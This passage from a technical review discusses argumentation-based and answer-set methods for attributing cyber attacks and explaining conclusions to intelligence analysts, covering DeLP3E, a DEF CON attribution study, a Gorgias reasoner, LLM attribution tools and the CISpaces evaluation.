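- It has had a cyber-warfare capability for five years or less: 10–30%.

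Having a laboratory or good universities is a reason to believe that Baja is capable, but a recent capability is a reason to believe that it is not. Neither argument is stronger than the other.

| Laboratory or universities | Capability five years old or less | DeLP's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Capable |
| Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| No | Yes | Not capable |
| No | No | Undecided |

The lower bound is the probability of the first row, and the upper bound is the probability of every row except the third. Many probability distributions fit the estimates, because the estimates are ranges and the method does not assume independence between the statements. The system uses linear programming to find the distributions that give the lowest and highest values. Shakarian and colleagues get 50% to 100%, but their calculation uses 80–100% for the universities. With the 70–90% that they state,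 the lower bound is 40%.

The interval runs from 40% to 100% for several reasons. If the three probabilities were exactly 80%, 80% and 20%, and the statements were independent, it would still run from 77% to 99%. Of those 22 points, 19 come from the conflict in the second row and 3 from the missing evidence in the fourth. An analyst who sees only the full interval cannot tell whether to improve the estimates, rank the rules or collect more evidence.

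To attribute an attack, the analyst lists suspects and evidence, and InCA returns the suspect with the highest probability. The definition does not specify how to compare overlapping intervals, such as 30–90% for one suspect and 50–60% for another. Ties are also a problem, as in the example program, which has the same structure as the sponsor case. Evidence points to two countries, Baja and Mojave, but strict rules allow only one culprit. Baja's motive and capability do not break the tie, because those arguments rely on presumptions and InCA ranks arguments from facts above them.

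Shakarian and colleagues illustrate specificity with a real dispute about Stuxnet, a worm that attacked an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The security company Symantec found that the code for attacking one type of controller was incomplete and concluded that it would not work. Ralph Langner, an expert on industrial control systems, replied that the code would work if something generated a missing block of data. Shakarian and colleagues expect DeLP to prefer Langner's argument, which uses more information, although this depends on how the analyst writes the rules. Researchers later found an older version of Stuxnet that generated the block.

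In 2014 InCA was a design without a finished implementation or any experiments.

### An example from incident response

Later versions of the framework, called DeLP3E, accept any probability model, such as a Bayesian network. *Belief Revision in Structured Probabilistic Argumentation* (2014) also considers how to revise the knowledge base when new information arrives. *Cyber Threat Analysis with Structured Probabilistic Argumentation* (Leiva, Simari and colleagues, 2019) applies DeLP3E to a small invented incident on a company's web server.

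The environmental model has three events: an attacker gains network access to the server, the server's software has a known vulnerability, and the attacker becomes able to run code on it. This gives eight worlds. Where the attacker has network access, the program presumes that the system is compromised and therefore vulnerable. In every world, it also presumes that the staff are qualified, which is a reason to believe the system is not vulnerable. The two arguments tie in the four worlds with network access, so DeLP warrants "not vulnerable" only in the other four. Those four worlds have probabilities of 0.10, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.10, so the lower bound on the probability of "not vulnerable" is 31%. The upper bound is 100% because DeLP never warrants "vulnerable".

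The known vulnerability has no effect on this result. In two of the four worlds without network access, with a combined probability of 19%, the server's software has a known vulnerability, but the program still concludes that the system is not vulnerable. The program's rule about old software concludes `webServerVulnerable`, and no rule connects that literal to `vulnerable`. Language models make the same naming mistake when they draft rules. A probability interval does not reveal this mistake, because the calculation treats the rules as complete.

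Leiva and colleagues checked all eight worlds, but each additional event doubles the number, so twenty events give more than a million. *Argumentation-Based Query Answering under Uncertainty with Application to Cybersecurity* (Garcia and Simari, 2022) therefore describes a system that samples worlds and returns approximate answers. A team that wants probabilities can also use answer-set methods. *smProbLog* combines probabilities with stable models and can represent probabilistic argumentation problems.

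### A contest with known culprits

Real attacks rarely have a confirmed culprit, which makes attribution methods hard to test. *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2015) used recordings of a contest at the 2013 DEF CON hacker conference. Each of 20 teams defended its own server and attacked the others, and the organisers recorded who sent what to whom. The recordings contain about 10 million attacks using about a million different exploits (pieces of code that take advantage of a vulnerability).

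Teams often captured and reused exploits that rivals had used against them. The researchers call an attack deceptive if several teams used the same exploit against the same target. Just under 35% of the distinct attacks were deceptive, but teams repeated them so often that almost 90% of all attacks were copies sent by teams other than the first user.

For each target, the researchers trained four classifiers on the first 90% of the attacks and tested them on naming the attacker in the rest. Guessing among the 19 possible attackers would be right about 5% of the time. The best classifier, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right 37% of the time, and the other three were right between 26% and 31% of the time. The classifiers used only counts of the bytes and processor instructions in each exploit, so they had no way to distinguish between teams that sent identical code.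 Most of the errors were on such copies.

Removing some of the copies from the training data, by keeping only the three most frequent users of each exploit, raised the accuracy slightly, to 42%. Keeping only the first user lowered it to 34%, so the copies contain information about who is likely to attack.

Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues (2016), in *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution*, then used DeLP to draw up a shorter list of suspects for each attack, from which the random forest chose one. They wrote the rules by hand and filled in values from the training data. The baseline program works as follows:

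- If only one team has used the exploit before, that team is the suspect.
- If several teams have used it, they are suspects, and the most frequent user has additional support. A strict rule excludes the first user.
- If the exploit is new, the program applies these rules to the three most similar earlier exploits.
- A team is not the culprit if the time since the exploit's last use does not fit the team's usual delay in copying.

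Exploits are copied so often that ruling out the first team to use one is right for most attacks, but the rule should be defeasible because teams also reuse their own exploits.

Attacks with new exploits made up almost 20% of the test data, and the baseline program misattributed more than 80% of them. The first extension therefore added the three teams that had produced the most exploits of their own to the suspects, and ignored earlier exploits that were not similar enough to the new one. The second extension covered teams that copied a known exploit for the first time during the test period. It treated an attack's timing as a reason to suspect a team if it matched that team's usual delay in copying exploits.

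| Method | Average number of suspects | Culprit on the list | Correct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest alone | 19 | Always | 37% |
| Baseline DeLP program | 5.9 | 66% | 50% |
| First extension | 5.0 | 68% | 53% |
| Both extensions | About 7.5 | 78% | 62% |

When the culprit was on the list, the random forest chose correctly about 76% of the time with the baseline program, and 78% and 79% with the extensions. About three quarters of the improvement from the extensions therefore came from keeping the culprit on the list more often, and the rest from better choices among the suspects. Even the best version removed the culprit in 22% of cases, and the random forest could not correct those errors. Accuracy also varied by target team, from 41% to 76%.

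#### What DeLP contributed

The DeLP rules use the order, frequency and timing of earlier attacks, which the random forest alone did not have. The increase from 37% to 62% therefore shows that the extra information and the rules help together, but it does not show that argumentation is better than another way of using the same information. The researchers could have separated the two effects by giving the classifier the timing and frequency data directly, or by replacing DeLP with a simple filter, but they did not run either test.

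DeLP's handling of ties was sometimes harmful. In the baseline program, a reason to suspect a team could tie with the evidence about its timing. DeLP then reached no conclusion about the team, and the system dropped it from the list of suspects as if it had been ruled out. This often removed every suspect when the culprit was copying an exploit for the first time. Nunes and colleagues consider this the main reason the second extension helped so much.

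An answer-set program can rank suspects without ever emptying the list:

```
1 { culprit(T) : team(T) } 1.
:~ culprit(T), wrong_delay(T).         [1@2,T]
:~ culprit(T), not used_exploit(T).    [1@1,T]
```

Each answer set contains exactly one culprit, and the suspects are the culprits in the optimal answer sets. If any earlier users of the exploit have the right delay, they are the only suspects. Otherwise, the suspects are the other teams with the right delay or, if there are none, the earlier users. Nobody seems to have tried such a program on the contest data. None of these attribution studies runs answer sets and argumentation on the same data, and no other study seems to. The contest recordings would suit such a comparison, because researchers could measure the length of each list of suspects and how often it contains the culprit.

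Nunes, Shakarian and Simari described *Toward Argumentation-Based Cyber Attribution* as the first work to give experimental results for attribution with a formal logical framework. The 62% still appears to be the best measured result for DeLP on this problem, but the contest was much easier than a real investigation. The culprit was always one of 19 known teams, and most had left many earlier attacks to learn from. Copying an exploit was also a quick way to score points, whereas a real attacker may copy another group's methods to get that group blamed. Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues later released open-source software for running contests that produce attribution data that includes deception (*Enhanced data collection for cyber attribution*, 2018).

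### Rules taken from public reports

Karafili, Wang and Lupu (2019), in *An Argumentation-Based Reasoner to Assist Digital Investigation and Attribution of Cyber-Attacks*, worked with real attacks instead. They extracted about 200 rules by hand from public reports on past attacks and encoded them in Gorgias, a tool for argumentation with priorities between rules. For example, one rule makes a group that claims responsibility a possible culprit, but a higher-priority rule excludes anyone who lacks the capability.

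The rules form three layers. Technical rules concern evidence such as the code and the origin of the traffic, operational rules concern motives and capabilities, and strategic rules concern who was responsible. Karafili and colleagues show how the layers work together on an attack that disrupted the websites of US banks in September 2012:

1. Technical: the attack needed a high level of skill, so it needed large resources.
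2. Operational: Iran is on a list of major cyber powers, so it has the resources and therefore the capability.
3. Operational: the United States had imposed sanctions on Iran less than a year earlier, and the attack had a specific target, so Iran had a political motive.
4. Strategic: Iran had both the motive and the capability, so it is a possible culprit.

Two encoding decisions affect this result. Iran is on the list because an article called it a "notable player", which the researchers entered as "superpower". The program also assumed that the attack had a specific target because the file listed "US banks" as a single target. If the analyst had entered each bank separately, the program would have used another rule to conclude that there was no specific target, and the rule in step 3 would not have applied.

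Assuming a missing condition in this way is called abduction. The reasoner may assume certain conditions unless it can derive that they are false, and it reports these assumptions as evidence to collect. To keep the computation fast, it gives a first list of suggestions rather than every possible one.

Karafili and colleagues tested the reasoner on published examples, without taking a position on who was really responsible:

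| Attack | Possible culprits |
|---|---|
| Stuxnet | United States, Israel |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | "Guardians of Peace" (a group that claimed the attack), North Korea, Iran |
| US banks, 2012 | Iran, and a hacker group after the analyst added its claim of responsibility |
| Conficker (a computer worm) | None; the reasoner suggested looking for parties with an interest in Ukraine |

They report that, when given most of the evidence, the reasoner either agreed with the public attribution or included it among other possibilities. This is weak evidence of accuracy because they give no success rate or average number of suspects, and both the rules and the test cases come from public analyses of well-known attacks. The list of suspects also depends on which political conflicts the user enters. For Stuxnet, the reasoner would have named any country with a motive and enough resources.

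Karafili and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in one attribution can spread to later ones. The attribution of the Sony attack to North Korea relied partly on the claim that North Korea had attacked South Korean banks in 2013. If an analyst enters an earlier attribution as a fact and it is wrong, the mistake carries over to every later case that depends on it. It is safer to record only that somebody made the attribution, as with an informant's report.

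They also criticise DeLP3E for requiring a probability for every piece of evidence and for lacking knowledge of political conflicts. The first objection is fair, although DeLP3E's forerunner InCA accepts probability ranges. The second applies less to the framework than to particular programs, since the InCA example already includes motives and conflicts between countries.

### Attribution by language models

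More recent systems give the evidence to a language model and use no written rules. Rani and Shukla (2025), in *AURA*, collected 2,229 reports by security companies on hacking groups. They tested the models on 30 of these, published after the models' training data ended, and let the models search the rest. For each test report, GPT-4o extracted details such as techniques, malware and dates, and a model then chose the group responsible from more than 150 known ones.

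GPT-4o named the right group for 63% of the reports, and its two best guesses included the right group for 73%. It named the right country for 87%. Some wrong answers named another group from the same country, such as APT29 instead of APT28, both of which analysts link to Russia. An answer counted as correct if any of three attempts was correct, so a single attempt would probably score lower. But the models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger.

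AURA's 63% is close to DeLP's 62% in the contest, but the two figures measure different things. The contest had 19 suspects and a recorded culprit. In AURA's test, the "right" answer is whatever the security company concluded, and the evidence is what that company chose to publish. The test therefore measures agreement with the company's analysts, who may have been fooled by planted clues. AURA also writes a justification for each answer, but Rani and Shukla scored these for qualities such as fluency and clarity, not for whether the reasons support the attribution.

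*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) includes more direct tests, such as deciding whether a clue is deliberately misleading. It also asks models to explain which evidence matters most, but scores the explanations by how closely their wording matches a reference answer. A model could therefore lose points for a good explanation that is worded differently.

Planting clues is also becoming easier. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, found that when AI agents imitating known hacking groups succeeded in their simulated attacks, 55–80% of their techniques matched the groups' documented profiles. This weakens any rule that infers the culprit from a resemblance to earlier attacks, whether an analyst writes the rule or a language model applies it implicitly. Resemblance is still some evidence, so in a logic program it is better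 to give the rule a low grade than to add an undercutter that applies to every such inference, which would make the resemblance worthless. With a low grade, the resemblance can support an attribution when nothing contradicts it, but cannot override a better source.

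## Explaining conclusions to analysts

AURA's written justifications may read well without matching what led the language model to its answer. A system that reasons with explicit rules can build its explanation from the rules that produced the conclusion. The explanation the analyst sees depends on the method, as the informant case with equally ranked rules shows. The informant's report supports the meeting, but hostile control of the informant counts against it. Source 1 indicates that he is under hostile control (k), and source 2 indicates that he is not.

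### Trees of arguments

DeLP builds dialectical trees to answer a query, so it already has the material for an explanation. García and Simari define the explanation of an answer as all the trees for the literal and for its denial, including those whose first argument fails. For the meeting, there are two:

```
meeting: informant's report                        defeated
└─ ¬meeting: source 1, so k, so no meeting         undefeated

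¬meeting: source 1, so k, so no meeting            defeated
├─ ¬k: source 2                                    undefeated
└─ meeting: informant's report                     undefeated
```

Neither tree has an undefeated argument at its root, so the answer is "undecided", and the analyst can see which report blocks which conclusion. The same display also shows why a conclusion was or was not accepted.

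The analyst needs both trees, because the upper one alone suggests that nobody disputes source 1. The trees leave out replies that DeLP's conditions exclude, so they don't show why source 2 did not help the informant. A better display would list each excluded reply with the condition it broke.

Software for defeasible logic can report the steps of a proof. In the version that accepts the meeting, if the interface reports only that k is unprovable, analysts won't see that source 1 supports k and source 2 contradicts it.

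### Adding reasons to an answer set

In the answer-set encoding of the informant case, each defeasible rule applies unless the program can derive the opposite of its conclusion. Apart from the reports, the three answer sets are {meeting, -k}, {meeting, k} and {-meeting, k}. They list conclusions without the reasons for them. *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (Schulz and Toni, 2014) illustrates this problem with an eye doctor who plans laser surgery for a short-sighted student. His decision-support program recommends lens implants instead, and its answer set gives him no way to judge whether the program or his own plan is wrong.

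Schulz and Toni build their explanations on the match between answer sets and stable extensions. Their Attack Tree starts from an argument for the literal and shows the arguments that attack it, the arguments that attack those, and so on. Here is one for the meeting in the answer set {meeting, -k}, where "in" marks arguments that belong to the extension:

```
in: meeting, from the informant's report, if not -meeting
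└─ out: -meeting, from source 1 and k, if not -k and not meeting
   └─ in: -k, from source 2, if not k
      └─ out: k, from source 1, if not -k
         └─ in: -k, from source 2, if not k
            └─ and so on without end
```

The endless repetition shows that source 2 prevails only on the assumption that source 1 is wrong, and the program has no evidence for that assumption. An equally correct tree for {-meeting, k} explains why there was no meeting.

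Schulz and Toni also flatten the tree into pairs of literals, which they call an ABA-Based Answer Set Justification, after assumption-based argumentation. For the same answer set, it looks roughly like this:

```
informant_report, not -meeting   support    meeting
-meeting                         attacks    not -meeting
not -k                           supports   -meeting
-k                               attacks    not -k
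source2, not k                   support    -k
k                                attacks    not k
not -k                           supports   k
```

A graph of these pairs is finite and shows the endless branch as a loop between k and -k. The graph is easier to display, but the analyst has to notice the loop.

### Proof trees from s(CASP)

The system s(CASP) starts from a question and works backwards through the rules, without first replacing variables with names. It returns only the part of an answer set that the question needs. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, describe how it turns the search into an explanation in English. To justify a `not` condition, it generates extra rules that define when a literal fails. Working through these rules by hand for the query `meeting` gives an explanation of this form:

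```
meeting holds, because
   informant_report holds, and
   there is no evidence that -meeting holds, because
      there is no evidence that k holds, because
         source1 holds, and
         -k holds, because
            source2 holds, and
            we assume that there is no evidence that k holds
```

The line about source 1 may puzzle a reader who doesn't know that the generated rules repeat conditions an earlier rule has already covered. This repetition saves searching. The last line matters most because there the explanation relies on an assumption instead of evidence.

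In the eye doctor's case, s(CASP) explains why the program does not recommend laser surgery. The patient is a student and nothing on file shows that his parents are rich, so the program treats him as short of money. The doctor can ask him whether they are. Another rule would also have excluded the surgery, but s(CASP) gives only one reason when one is enough. So if his parents turned out to be rich, the recommendation might stay the same, which would surprise the doctor.

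s(CASP) explains why a literal belongs to at least one answer set. The queries `meeting` and `-meeting` both succeed, the second with an explanation that assumes k. An analyst who asks only whether the meeting took place therefore gets a convincing "yes", even though cautious reasoning leaves the question open.

### Explanations for clingo

Two tools add explanations to the answer sets of ordinary solvers such as clingo. Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020), in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, present xclingo, which lets the programmer attach a message in plain language to each rule. Its second version connects each literal to the positive conditions of a rule that supports it. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023) proves that every answer set has at least one explanation of this kind. For the meeting, xclingo would show something like this:

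```
The informant reported the meeting, so it took place
└─ The file contains the informant's report
```

xclingo's explanations omit `not` conditions, so the explanation is the same for {meeting, -k} and {meeting, k}, although the informant is under hostile control in one of them. xclingo also cannot explain why a literal is absent.

The other tool, xASP2, comes from work presented in *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (2023). Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, describe its method in a survey of such tools. It first computes the well-founded model, then looks for a smallest set of further literals that it must assume false to derive the answer set. For {meeting, -k}, the only one is k:

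```
meeting
├─ informant_report           fact
└─ -meeting is false
   └─ k is false              assumption
```

This display is probably the most useful of these to an analyst because it separates the reports from the assumption and shows that the account depends on the informant not being under hostile control.

Explaining many answer sets one at a time is slow. Arias and colleagues use a program in which Bob either goes to the opera or stays at home each day of the week, and must stay at home on Monday. Clingo returns 64 answer sets, while s(CASP) returns a single answer, that Bob can go on any day except Monday. Arias and colleagues found that xclingo took ten times as long as s(CASP) to explain the results.

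### "Why not?" and "why undecided?"

An analyst who asks why the program accepts one claim often wants to know why it does not accept another. Eiter and colleagues describe a method that answers such contrastive questions by looking for the smallest change to the program that would produce an answer set with the other claim. If an analyst looking at the answer set {meeting, -k} asks why there was a meeting rather than none, no change is necessary, because {-meeting, k} is already an answer set. The explanation then consists of the rules for each claim and an empty list of changes, which shows the analyst that the rival account is equally possible.

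When a program has no answer set, as with the plain encoding of the Vienna case, another method finds a smallest set of rules that cannot hold together. Here that set contains the defaults for the flight record, the intercept and the passport stamp, and the two strict rules about where the buyer was, but not the warehouse report. Eiter and colleagues think it is unclear how to present such sets to non-experts, although this has worked well in product configuration, where each rule has an obvious meaning to the customer.

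Many other questions reduce to explaining why a program has no answer set. To explain why a claim belongs to every answer set, software can add a constraint that forbids the claim and explain why no answer set remains. To explain why an account has the lowest total penalty, it can require a lower penalty and explain why no answer set meets that requirement. Eiter and colleagues found no method specifically for explaining optimal answer sets, and of the eight tools they compared, only the debugger DWASP accepts weak constraints. A team that ranks sources by penalties will therefore have trouble explaining its results.

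The tools also explain one answer set at a time, so they can't give the analyst a single explanation of why a claim is in some answer sets and not in others. DeLP's trees can give a single explanation. An answer-set system can come close by showing one answer set with the claim and one without it, each with the assumptions that xASP2 would report.

### How CISpaces presents hypotheses

CISpaces gives analysts explanations as diagrams that they partly draw themselves. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software turns a diagram into rules. Boxes that share a supporting link become the conditions of one rule, and a box that no supporting link leads to becomes a premise. An opposing link lets one statement attack another, but only in one direction unless the analyst also draws a link back.

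If several boxes share an opposing link, the software combines them into one objection. Analysts can therefore enter the Vienna case without strict rules by drawing three opposing links, each from two of the claims about the flight, the meeting and Cairo to the third. The software would then find three preferred extensions, each keeping two of the claims. The three links have the same effect as the reversed forms of a strict rule, and leaving one out would again favour one source by accident.

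The software offers each preferred extension as a hypothesis. In a later version of the Kish scenario, people have fallen ill, and either a planted bomb or gas from a reaction between bacteria and chlorine may have caused an explosion at a pumping station. There are three hypotheses about these events. One depends on a report that emergency services were using local water, but the report's recorded history shows that it is a year old. When the analyst enters this objection, two hypotheses remain, and the one about gas no longer explains the illness, so the analyst can see what to investigate next.

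A demonstration version also let analysts label information as "probable" or "possible". The software used these labels to estimate how likely each hypothesis was to be justified (Toniolo, Li and colleagues, 2015, *Enabling Intelligence Analysis through Agent-Support*).

#### Critical questions

Analysts can label a supporting link with an argumentation scheme, a common pattern of reasoning that comes with a list of critical questions. Under the scheme for expert opinion, a claim is plausible if an expert in the relevant field asserts it. Its critical questions include whether the expert is credible and whether other experts agree. Toniolo and colleagues worked with analysts to choose the schemes that analysts use most, such as reasoning from cause to effect and identifying a person from past actions.

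When the analyst selects a critical question, CISpaces adds a box with the unfavourable answer and an opposing link. In the Kish scenario, a laboratory run by an aid organisation reports toxic bacteria in the water. If the analyst asks whether the laboratory is a credible expert, the claim about bacteria is unsupported until someone gives a reason to trust the laboratory. Without such a reason, two of the three hypotheses fail.

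This is a good defence against forgetting to check a source, but it also lets a question with no evidence behind it defeat a report. In the informant case, asking about the informant's credibility would leave the reported meeting unsupported even if nobody had ever accused him of anything. An explanation should therefore show whether each objection comes from a report or from an unanswered question.

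### What analysts thought of CISpaces

Toniolo and colleagues first held a three-hour discussion with five experienced analysts from an international agency. The analysts said that they were used to informal argument and that reports should include the alternatives they had rejected. Above all, they wanted new tools to save time.

Six other analysts from the UK and the US evaluated the finished prototype by watching a ten-minute video, without using the software. The video showed how to build an analysis, apply schemes, collect answers from the public, check where information came from and evaluate hypotheses. The analysts then rated 35 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and answered 17 open questions. The statements followed the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard questionnaire for predicting whether people will adopt a system, and covered the analysts' experience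 with similar tools, the usefulness of CISpaces and the analysts' intention to use it.

The median rating was above neutral for most statements about CISpaces. The analysts agreed that it could make analyses more robust, increase confidence in their accuracy, and help analysts express their thinking and decide between hypotheses. They were less positive that it would save time. One wrote that drawing the diagrams would "increase the time required tenfold", and another thought the tool might be better for training. Several liked seeing rival hypotheses side by side and following a colleague's reasoning. They thought it would be most useful for long-term analysis and for complex problems that involve many analysts.

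Toniolo and colleagues also tested a statistical model with seven expected links, for example that people who find a tool easier to use also find it more useful. Three links came out as expected, three went the opposite way, and one was negligible. They blame the small sample for the unexpected results. They also reversed the scale of three items whose answers ran against those for the other items in their group, so the model adds little to the plain ratings.

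The main complaint was that CISpaces did not fit the formats in which organisations receive information and deliver reports. Analysts doubted that it was compatible with their other systems, and one found it hard to see how information would flow into it. All of them wanted it to generate written reports. They also mentioned limited bandwidth and security rules that restrict sharing.

Toniolo and colleagues conclude that the drawbacks lie in the interface and the connections to other systems, not in the underlying methods. The study cannot show this. Analysts who only watched a video had no chance to find that a scheme didn't fit their evidence or that a hypothesis was missing, and nobody measured whether CISpaces leads to better conclusions. The method itself also requires time to draw arguments, at least until software can draft the diagrams. Toniolo and colleagues cite more direct evidence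 from another platform, SWARM, on which groups write reports together and discuss them with informal arguments. An evaluation found that SWARM improved the quality of the reports.

### Whether people reason as the semantics predict

An explanation is easier to follow if the method weighs objections roughly as its readers do. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies in which people judged a conclusion after reading an argument for it, an objection, and a reply that defeated the objection. The reply restored only some of their confidence in the conclusion. In formal semantics, however, a successful reply fully restores the argument, so the courier on the passenger list counts as having flown whether or not anyone raised the refund.

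The researchers also included cases in which two contradictory replies each defeat the objection. The grounded extension leaves the conclusion undecided, while every preferred extension contains it. People regained about as much confidence in it as they did after a single undisputed reply, which favours preferred extensions.

*Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* (Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, 2014) compared people's judgements of arguments in plain English with the results of a formal theory that ranks arguments. The two agreed in most cases. The exceptions seemed to come from what people already knew about the subject, which the formal version left out. Intelligence analysts also know a great deal that is not in the program, so when they disagree with its conclusion, the program may be missing a rule.

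Later results are less favourable to preferred extensions. In *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) gave participants twelve sets of three to eight arguments, with a diagram of the attacks. The grounded extension and CF2, a semantics that treats cycles of attacks differently, predicted people's judgements best. Some participants followed a simple strategy close to the grounded extension, and others followed a more demanding one closer to CF2.

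Toniolo, Norman and Oren (2018), in *Enumerating Preferred Extensions*, found that people tend to believe a conclusion more if it belongs to more preferred extensions. Any tool that lists hypotheses could therefore mislead analysts, who are likely to read the list as odds. The hotel bill in the Vienna case showed that the list does not give odds.

None of these studies tested intelligence analysts, and agreement with ordinary judgement doesn't make a semantics right. People may accept a conclusion with two contradictory defences because they do not consider whether the same person forged both. The consequences of a wrong conclusion are a better basis for choosing a semantics, while the experiments are more useful for deciding what to display. For instance, an interface can follow the grounded extension and still mark accepted claims that survived an objection, since people reasonably trust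 these less.

### Tidy explanations of weak rules

All these explanations are faithful to the program, but they are not evidence that the program is right. In the web-server example, mismatched names kept a known vulnerability from affecting the result. The dialectical tree for "not vulnerable" would still look complete, because a conflict the program cannot detect leaves no gap in the tree.

Plain-language messages can also mislead analysts. If a programmer attaches "A reliable informant reported the meeting" to a rule that never checks reliability, xclingo will print the message for every informant. Language models can also turn technical explanations into prose, and Eiter and colleagues report early work on this. A model that rewrites "we assume that there is no evidence that k holds" as "the informant is not under hostile control" misstates the explanation by turning an assumption about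 missing evidence into a claim of fact.

There are good reasons to shorten explanations. Eiter and colleagues cite a study in which grouping details helped people understand an explanation, while leaving details out reduced their mental effort. But a reader who makes less effort may feel more certain without understanding more. Cerutti, Norman and Toniolo, in *A Tool to Highlight Weaknesses and Strengthen Cases*, note that reading argument diagrams takes training that commanders may not have. CISpaces.org therefore writes reports that state each claim before its justification, in a style suited to speed reading, though a commander in a hurry may read only the claim.

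Toniolo and colleagues cite the British inquiry into the Iraq war, which found that government statements about weapons of mass destruction had "conveyed certainty without acknowledging the limitations of the intelligence". A program with a few defeasible rules and good templates could produce statements with the same flaw in seconds. Neither CISpaces study measured whether its explanations make analysts overconfident.

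The wording of the first sentence can reduce the danger. In the informant case, "The meeting took place, because the informant reported it" correctly describes one answer set. "The informant reported a meeting, but two equally good sources disagree about whether he is under hostile control" takes only a little longer to read and shows the commander what the conclusion depends on.
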